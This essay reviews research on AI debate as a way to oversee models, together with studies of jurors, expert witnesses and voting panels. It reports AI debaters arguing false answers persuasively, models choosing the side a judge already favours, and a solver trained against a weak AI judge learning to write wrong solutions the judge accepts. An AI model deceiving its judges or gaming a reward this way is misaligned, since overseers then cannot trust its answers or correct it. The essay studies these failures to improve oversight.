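Whether the truth wins may depend as much on the kind of question as on the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or comparing two immigration policies. In the last two cases, misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to beat the correct answer. A judge can check a proposed solution to the equations by substituting the numbers, but she may not recognise a real flaw in an argument about immigration policy even when an opponent points it out, as Liu and colleagues also note.

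### More persuasive debaters and a hidden story

Khan and colleagues provided the main early evidence that judges reach the right answer more often when both advocates are more skilled. In their 2024 experiments, AI models debated questions about long science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds, quoting from the story and criticising the other debater's case.

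A debater's persuasiveness was measured by how often judges chose its answer when it argued for both correct and incorrect answers. Matches between different debaters gave each one an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, so the difference between two ratings is the log-odds of winning in different units. A lead of 100 points equals natural log-odds of about 0.58, or a 64% chance of winning.

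Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive with a method called best-of-N, in which the debater writes several versions of its argument and an AI judge picks the most convincing one. This selection does not use the correct answer, so it could have strengthened the false side as easily as the true side. But the more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended correct answers. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of the same debater faced each other if that debater had a high rating, so in the formula, t was larger than f.

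Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo, 76% after consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges improved from 48% without help to 76% with debate. The human judges' accuracy also tended to rise with the debaters' ratings. There were only 21 human judges, although each made many judgments.

The researchers' software marked the quotations that really appeared in the story, so judges could see when a debater might have invented evidence. Jurors often lack this safeguard. Debaters could still mislead judges by quoting out of context, and a long story gives them many chances to do so. Khan and colleagues read through debates that ended in the wrong verdict and found that about two-thirds of the errors came from the truthful debater choosing quotations badly. A more skilful truthful debater would have had a real chance of winning these debates.

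Verified quotations help only judges who pay attention to them. AI judges tended to give them too little weight compared with unverified ones, even after a warning, until the researchers changed the judges' instructions. AI judges also favoured longer arguments and were influenced by which answer came first, so the researchers enforced word limits and averaged the verdicts across both answer orders.

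It is unclear how far these results extend beyond hidden stories. The judges lacked information that the debaters had but could understand it once they saw it, whereas a juror in the PCB case can read the animal study and still not know what it proves. Khan and colleagues also tried tasks in which nothing was hidden, and debate did not make judges more accurate than they were on their own. They spent only a few weeks on this and consider it weak evidence against debate. Even with the hidden stories, weaker AI judges gained little. Debate helped GPT-4 Turbo a great deal, but it helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear effect on GPT-3.5.

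Companies also train AI models to be honest, and a model told to defend a false answer sometimes concedes. Judges then pick the right answer easily, but this doesn't show how hard it is to refute a determined liar. Khan and colleagues chose the stories partly because models rarely conceded when debating them. Models conceded more often on mathematical and factual questions, where they struggled to make a plausible case for the wrong answer.

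### Debaters with beliefs of their own

Irving and colleagues' claim is about lying, but someone who sincerely defends a false answer is not lying and might argue just as well as someone who sincerely defends the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models argue better for positions they already hold. The researchers asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating and rewording each question. The debates used the 145 questions on which each model kept its answer after rewording. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, acted as judge.

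The models won more often when they defended positions they held, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the 2018 claim. But the judge is also an AI model, probably trained on similar text, and may already have agreed with many of the debaters' opinions. If so, the popular position would have won whether or not its advocate believed it. Comparing two models that hold opposite beliefs but defend the same answer would separate the two explanations.

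A further test makes the result harder to interpret. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief. It rated the arguments against the debater's belief higher, especially for clarity and relevance, even though that side tended to lose. Perhaps a debater has to work harder to defend a view it rejects, while the judge responds mainly to how plausible the position seems. The questions had no agreed correct answers, so none of these results shows whether the judge's verdicts were right.

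Before some debates, the researchers described to the model a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then let it choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favor. An advocate who can choose a position and cares only about winning may therefore tell the judge what she already believes. In AI debate, two such advocates could choose the same wrong answer, and the judge would hear no opposing case.

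The study also found that the second debater had an advantage when the debaters took turns. The second debater had the last word and could answer its opponent's latest argument in the same round, while the first had to wait until the next round. It isn't clear how much each of these benefits contributed, because the replies would no longer have made sense if the researchers had reversed the order of the speeches afterwards. The problem disappears if both debaters write at the same time without seeing each other's newest argument, as in the team's 2026 debates on technology.

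### Listeners who are already unsure

If truth helps an advocate because listeners can tell a sound argument from a false one, the advantage should depend on what listeners already know. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, looked for this advantage in conversations between people and a single AI adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The questions were hard, and people in a pilot study answered only 47% of them correctly. Each participant then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an AI model that argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong.

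Advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but only if the participant was already very confident in the answer the adviser was trying to change. This is probably because confident people often have reasons for their answer. If the answer is right, those reasons help them find the fault in a false argument. Someone who is guessing has nothing to compare the argument with, so a fluent explanation of the wrong answer may sound as good as an explanation of the right one. When advisers named an answer without discussing it, they were no more persuasive when that answer was right.

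The first experiment ended with a question on which the participant had been among the least confident. Advisers that had been right in all four earlier conversations shifted confidence towards their answer by an estimated 45 points. Among participants for whom that answer was false, the estimated shift was 46 points. These results show no sign that true answers were more persuasive, but with only 40 people in the larger group and 24 in the smaller, a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

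People could learn which advisers to trust when they got feedback after each conversation, but apparently not from the quality of the arguments alone. Across the experiments, consistently wrong advisers persuaded people who never learned the correct answers 48% of the time, and consistently right ones persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback, wrong advisers persuaded people 21% of the time and right ones 67%.

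These findings are discouraging for unsophisticated judges, who are by definition unsure of the answer. But in that experiment, nobody contradicted the adviser. In the COVID-19 experiment, the people who were least sure of their first answer were far more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. An opponent may give unsure listeners the reasons for doubt that they lack. The comparison only suggests this, because the two experiments used different questions and different people.

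### When an AI judge benefits from a critic

Developers may need far more verdicts than people have time to give, so they would like weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. Unlike the judges in Khan's experiments, these judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

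Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages two scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each score combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with how often the judge gives it in cases that deserve it. Simple accuracy would reward a judge who approves everything. If 70% of solutions were correct, such a judge would have an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 41%.

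| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
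| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions but remained significant. Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Differences in problem-solving ability do not explain which pairs benefited. Qwen3.5-35B was 13 points better than its judge at solving the programming problems and gave no benefit, while the larger Qwen model was under 9 points better and helped a great deal.

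The judge also had to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the pairs that benefited, a critic might name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge would test it. In the other two pairs, judges checked much less once a critic was present and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. The critics in these two pairs were also no better than the judge at spotting errors, so the study can't show how much each condition matters by itself. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are few and that stronger models may simply be better at both spotting errors and checking claims.

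Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. That is surprising if debate helps mainly because each side can answer the other. But these critics were free to agree with the solution, so they were more like independent reviewers than advocates with an assigned side. The experiment shows that a knowledgeable critic can help a weaker judge, but it is weaker evidence about debates between two advocates who both want to win.

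Carro and colleagues assigned sides to copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which debated scientific and technical developments. Humans and AI models judged the same debates. Several of the AI models judged without instructions to hold any particular belief.

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
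| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, answered nearly three-quarters of the questions correctly before the debate but did no better than chance afterward. Two other small models also became less accurate, though not significantly. Most of the larger models already answered correctly before the debate, so it could do little to improve their accuracy, whereas the human judges had started out much less accurate.

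Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater to benefit from debate, and Gemma may be too weak to evaluate the arguments. Human judges are harder to explain this way. The gap between them and the debater is presumably the largest, yet they became more accurate. The researchers did not measure or vary the gap directly, and they consider the explanation tentative.

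Some judges were also told to adopt a true or a false general belief about each topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. With the true belief, it rose from 91% to 93% after a debate and fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy. A debate always contains arguments for what the judge already believes, and Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have used them to keep its view. By contrast, when Gemini 2.5 Pro had the false belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after a debate. Judges were told both to keep to their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so some of these results may reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

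### Training advocates to win

The models in these experiments were not trained to persuade their particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this, both with and without an opponent. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on rewards from another AI model. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors without doing the task better.

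In the solver role, which Kenton and colleagues call Alice, the model solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model voted eight times on whether each final answer was right, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the version with an opponent, the same model also learned to play Bob, who criticised Alice's solution and received the remaining share. If Alice won six of the eight votes, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

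Without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right from wrong. With Bob as her opponent, the judge performed well for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Her peak accuracy was 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with him. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap that remained without him.

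The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points at the peak, because a developer who lacks the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop. However, Alice may have exploited the judge later partly because she learned more slowly. The debate version used a learning rate a quarter as large, and only half of each training batch went towards improving her solutions.

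When the researchers used an even weaker judge, the model without an opponent learned to exploit it sooner. In the debate version, letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism compensated for the weaker judge. This result fits the 2018 argument better than Elasky and colleagues' finding that further rounds made no difference does. One possible reason for the difference is that an untrained critic gives an honest opinion the first time, whereas a critic trained to win may raise objections that need an answer.

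Having an opponent does not by itself protect the judge from exploitation, because the opponent can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no limit on how much Bob, the critic, could write, he soon won on almost every question, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default when developers train debaters without restrictions. Limiting Bob to 150 words prevented it in these experiments, but also kept him from properly explaining some valid objections.

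Other training experiments have had conflicting results. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions to mathematics problems became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers had limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. It is unknown whether this explains why the results differ.

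### What makes skill help the truth

Skill or a capable critic helped most in settings where the judge could check the fact that decided the dispute. The digit judge saw real pixels, Khan's judges saw confirmed quotations, and the better code judges could work through a counterexample. When the judge can check the decisive fact, a skilled truthful advocate can lead her to it. When she can't, she has to decide which advocate to believe, and extra skill may help the false side just as much.

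A judge who can check facts can still be misled if she makes a predictable mistake about one of them, as the judge who took 91 for a prime did. The danger is greater when advocates argue before the same judge many times, because they can learn her mistakes. A model trained against a fixed AI judge has many chances to do this. Lawyers have fewer with a jury that sits for a single trial, but they can still learn the mistakes that most jurors share.

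The truthful advocate also needs enough skill and opportunity to answer the other side. A gap between the advocates in either can cancel the benefit even if the judge generally favours the truth, as the formula shows. The rules can create such a gap, for instance by giving one side the last word or letting it make more claims than the other can address.

Elasky and colleagues propose checking two of these conditions before relying on a critic: whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Developers can run both checks on problems with known answers, but they would have to repeat the checks as training continues, because an advocate may later find weaknesses in the judge that it had missed.

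## What makes judges harder to sway

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable scientific evidence. If a judge admitted some by mistake, the justices expected other safeguards to limit its effect on the jury: instructions on the burden of proof, cross-examination, and contrary evidence, perhaps from an opposing expert. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera spent much of the next 30 years testing these expectations, and she describes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

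A safeguard can make jurors more suspicious without making their verdicts more accurate. Suppose a sound study deserves a weight of 1.39 on the log-odds scale, like the animal study in the PCB example, and a worthless study deserves zero. A juror who can't tell them apart gives either one a weight of 1. If a safeguard makes her suspicious of all experts, she might cut that weight to 0.3. That is closer to the right weight when the study is worthless, but further from it when the study is sound. Her weighting improves in both cases only if she learns to tell sound studies from worthless ones.

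### Opposing experts and cross-examination

In 2008, Levett and Kovera had jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. They varied the quality of the expert's research and whether the prosecution called no expert, one who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or one who criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors voted guilty more often when the prosecution had an expert. It made no difference whether that expert discussed the methods, or whether the defence expert's research was sound. According to Kovera, this study and a 2009 follow-up found that opposing testimony led jurors to question whether other scientists accepted the research, and so to doubt both experts.

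That doubt is reasonable up to a point, because a juror who can't evaluate the research learns from the second expert that somebody qualified disputes it. But a party facing sound science can also hire someone to dispute it, and in this experiment doing so worked as well against good research as against bad. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, used a murder case to test several changes to the safeguard meant to correct for the influence of jurors' attitudes and experts' credentials. She concluded that the changes might help but needed more research.

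An opponent may also fail to change which kind of expert jurors prefer. *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making* (Krauss and Sales, 2001) compared two kinds of testimony in death-penalty sentencing. A clinical expert gives a professional opinion of the defendant, while an actuarial expert relies on statistics about similar people. Actuarial testimony has the stronger scientific basis, but mock jurors gave more weight to the clinical opinion, even after the other side had used adversary procedures to challenge the testimony. The type of procedure seemed to make little difference. *The effects of rational and experiential information processing of expert testimony* (2004) notes that a 2003 study found the same preference.

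Kovera reports that one kind of opposing expert did help. In a 2015 experiment with Jones, jurors responded to the quality of the research when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take them through a study's flaws and explain why each one undermined its conclusions. The demonstration probably worked because jurors could follow the criticism for themselves and no longer had to decide which expert to believe.

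Cross-examination has a similarly mixed record. In a 2015 experiment by Austin and Kovera, scientifically informed questions helped jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group. In a 1999 study, cross-examination did not help jurors spot a measure that failed to capture what it was supposed to, and in a 2019 study it did not help them spot an unreliable psychological test. A missing control group may be easier to explain in a few questions.

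The lawyer also has to notice the flaw. In 2002, Kovera and her colleagues showed lawyers a description of a psychologist's planned testimony, based on either a good study or a flawed one. 95% of the lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whatever the study's quality. Few planned to cross-examine the expert about the study's design, and those who did were as likely to attack the good study as the flawed ones. If jurors hear the same objections to every study, those objections can't help them tell which studies are weak.

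### Penalties, verification and reasons

Mock trials rarely have a known correct verdict, so they can't show directly whether a safeguard makes jurors more accurate. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, used mathematics problems instead. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, a US college admissions test. They won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, the researchers picked two participants as experts and showed them the answer. Each expert then told the remaining participants that the answer was "a" or "b". One expert gained when these listeners answered correctly and the other expert's interests conflicted with theirs, but the listeners did not know which was which.

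The listeners did better than a control group that worked alone, even though game theory predicted that they would ignore both experts because lying carried no penalty. The improvement came from problems on which both experts told the truth, because listeners tended to believe an answer that both gave. Agreement between rivals is good evidence, but professional advocates rarely agree on the question the judge has to decide. They agree more often on smaller points, as when the company in the PCB case conceded that the plaintiff had been exposed.

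In many conditions, the experts told the truth more often when they faced a penalty for lying or a chance that someone would check their statements, and the listeners did better still. Small penalties could work as well as large ones. Listeners also did better when the experts exchanged reasons for their answers. The experts in that condition always contradicted each other and were no more truthful than before, so the reasons themselves must have helped.

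Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, then compared participants with high and low SAT math scores to see whether these measures helped those who needed them most. When the experts only stated their answers, low scorers consistently made worse decisions than high scorers. With penalties, verification or an exchange of reasons, low scorers improved enough to close the gap. However, exchanging reasons did not close the gap between hard and easy problems.

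These results are more encouraging than those for opposing experts in mock trials, probably partly because a student can check a reason for a mathematical answer within a minute, for instance by putting a number into an equation, while a juror can't check a claim about rat livers that way. The experts on the mathematical problems were also students chosen for a single problem, and some told the truth against their own interests. Professional advocates might lie more skilfully and fear a small penalty less, particularly on matters of opinion, where lies are hard to prove.

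### Professional judges, instructions and checklists

Professional judges seem to be little better than jurors at spotting weak science. In 2000, Kovera and McAuliff asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The study's quality did not affect their decisions. In 2019, Chorn and Kovera varied the reliability of an intelligence test, and judges were likely to admit the evidence either way. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, which summarises the 2019 study, concludes that judges, lawyers and jurors were all largely insensitive to scientific quality.

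These judges were deciding whether a jury should hear the evidence, and some may have admitted a weak study because they expected the other side to expose its flaws. Their decisions don't show how much weight they would have given the study in a verdict. The trial judges Hastie and Pennington observed paid more attention than jurors to witnesses' credibility, which may help them resist a persuasive liar but is less help against an honest expert who relies on a bad study.

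More capable AI judges are also harder to sway, though they can still be swayed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared AI models that had to choose the better of two answers. The very small Qwen3-1.7B changed its choice 32% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Several versions of a stronger model, MiniMax, did so 12% to 15% of the time. A measure of bias towards answers padded with harmless filler was 0.55 for the small model and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

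Instructions are easy to give, but jurors often have to correct for an influence without being shown how large it is. Conley and colleagues' warnings about speaking style, for example, did not reduce its effect on how convincing a witness seemed. Valerie Hans, a law professor at Cornell, proposes more active reforms, in which jurors would take notes, ask questions, discuss the case during the trial and receive tutorials on the science. Questions seem especially promising because they can reveal a misunderstanding that neither advocate has noticed. Discussing the case before hearing all the evidence is risky, because jurors might form a shared leaning early that affects how they interpret the rest.

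Jurors might use a checklist to check whether a study had a control group, or whether two experts relied on the same data. They could also use a scoring rubric to rate each side's evidence before choosing a winner. Either tool would direct their attention to the evidence, but they would still need to recognise a good answer. Kovera's experiments tested cross-examination and opposing experts, so they don't show whether such tools would work for jurors. Developers already give rubrics to AI judges, but these judges can still make the same mistakes as each other.

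### The arithmetic of panels

A panel can compensate for individual mistakes if its members make different ones. Suppose seven judges vote independently, and each is right with probability p. The probability that at least four are right is

35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

If seven judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 71% of the time. If a persuasive false case lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 29% of the time. The votes can still be independent, but the panel fails because the same case pushes every judge toward the same wrong answer.

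The next table adds the rhetoric from Liu and colleagues' detective experiment, which was worth 0.37 on the log-odds scale.

| What the panel hears | Each judge right | Majority of seven right |
|---|---|---|
| Equally persuasive presentations | 60% | 71% |
| Rhetoric on the truthful side only | 68% | 85% |
| Rhetoric on the false side only | 51% | 52% |
| A false case that pulls every judge down to 40% | 40% | 29% |

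Switching the rhetoric from the truthful side to the false side lowers a single judge's accuracy by about 18 percentage points and the panel's by about 33. A panel therefore makes the verdict more sensitive to any cue that affects all its members. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy for the blind spots that AI debaters might exploit, but warns that juries can amplify an error when the jurors share the bias behind it.

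### Human panels after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel in their experiments on scientific and technological developments. In one experiment, people read a debate and answered alone. In two others, they also discussed their answers afterwards, either for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, or with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. To test voting, the researchers sorted 216 people from all three experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Using only the answers people gave before any discussion, they counted each group's majority vote, then counted again with votes weighted by confidence.

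| Procedure | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion between people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The voting figures count group decisions, while the discussion figures count individual answers. Both kinds of voting showed statistically significant gains after the debate. Weighting votes by confidence produced only two more correct groups out of 72 than a simple majority, too few to show that it is better. Weighting also depends on confident people being right more often, and they weren't in the detective experiment.

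The 216 voters' individual accuracy rose by 13 points, and the accuracy of the majorities rose by 19. Roughly this difference would be expected if the votes were independent. When each judge's accuracy rises from 45% to 58%, the accuracy of a majority of three rises from 43% to 62%. Voting seems to have magnified an improvement the debates had already produced, and it would have magnified a decline too. Groups in which most members started with the false general belief about the topic were right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards, so most of them still chose the wrong statement.

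Discussion between people did not make them more accurate. Of the 127 participants, 6 switched to the correct statement and 7 switched away from it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Confidence rose about as much among those who talked to the AI models, and their small gain in accuracy was not significant. Those models were defending assigned statements, so the conversation was closer to a second debate than to a discussion between jurors.

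### AI panels and the pull of the majority

Carro and colleagues also assembled panels of three or seven AI judges. They told some judges on each panel to hold the true general belief about a topic and the others to hold the false one, so that one side outnumbered the other by one. The false belief had the majority in half the panels, which explains why accuracy stayed near 50%. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, voting among three judges raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant change, and seven judges did no better.

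Judges in the uniform panels tended to follow the majority when they discussed their answers. In panels of three, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the researchers required a unanimous decision, 54% of minority judges changed their answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Most of this drop came from panels in which the majority had started with the true belief.

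| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the correct answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, even though the correct judges had been more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive in such panels, which would count against the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that a model told to hold a false belief may follow that instruction more rigidly. The evidence is thin, because the gap was not statistically significant after controlling for the judges' confidence.

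Discussion helped varied panels, whose members came from five different models. It raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven from 58% to 64%, a significant gain, while the accuracy of uniform panels of seven fell slightly, from 51% to 48%. The researchers also gave the judges in varied panels different demographic identities, such as a religion or a political party, so it is unclear whether the models or the identities made the difference. They did not test voting in varied panels.

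### How many votes a panel really has

Judges built on different models can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

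effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members erred independently. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Better methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy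 lost to shared errors, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

Some of these shared errors may be differences of interpretation. In half of the wrong answers that all nine judges gave, the judges saw a contradiction where most people did not, perhaps because the models use the word "contradiction" more broadly. People's errors also overlap, but less. By the same measure, human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of questions.

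Copies of one model make even more similar errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of copies of Qwen3 models on one test. By Kohli's formula, seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 count as 1.04 independent votes. Copies of MiniMax models had a correlation of about 0.7, so seven of them count as about 1.3 votes. Panels of different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

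*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases in which Jev, an AI judge that scores answers against rubrics, had been confidently wrong. It gave these cases to three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In 82 of the 83 cases that all three scored, their median verdict repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some of the labels used to mark Jev wrong may themselves be mistaken, since four judges rarely agree so completely by accident. If the labels are right, a developer who used the three models to check Jev would have missed almost all of these errors.

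None of these judges heard opposing advocates. Advocates might point out a mistake that all the judges would otherwise make, or persuade them to make a new one.

### Matching the safeguard to the cause

Judges can most easily correct for exaggerated confidence when they can see how often an adviser has been right, as Sah and colleagues' participants could when they received feedback. Developers can compile such a record for an AI adviser by testing it on questions with known answers. Courts could keep a similar record for experts whose predictions can later be checked. The record has to come from comparable cases, because an adviser who is reliable on routine questions may mislead when the stakes are high.

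Speaking order needs a different remedy, which depends on whether the judge is an AI or a person. An AI judge can decide the same case in both orders, and developers can average the results or discard verdicts that change. A person can't forget the first hearing, so half of a human panel could watch recorded speeches in one order and half in the other. Order would then sway the two halves in opposite directions, and its effect would largely cancel out when they voted.

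To keep false claims from swaying a judge, someone has to check the facts. Software can flag invented quotations. A critic can name an input on which a program fails, but this helps only if the judge then tests it. Checking takes time, so it works better with a limit on how many claims each side may make.

A varied panel is most useful against errors that remain after these steps and vary between judges. Its members should have different knowledge and, if they are AI models, their errors on test questions should overlap as little as possible. They should also vote before they discuss the case, so that a correct minority isn't talked out of its view before the votes are counted. Adding members doesn't help against a tactic that works on all of them, so whoever sets the rules has to deal with it before the panel hears the case, for instance by giving both sides the same word limit.
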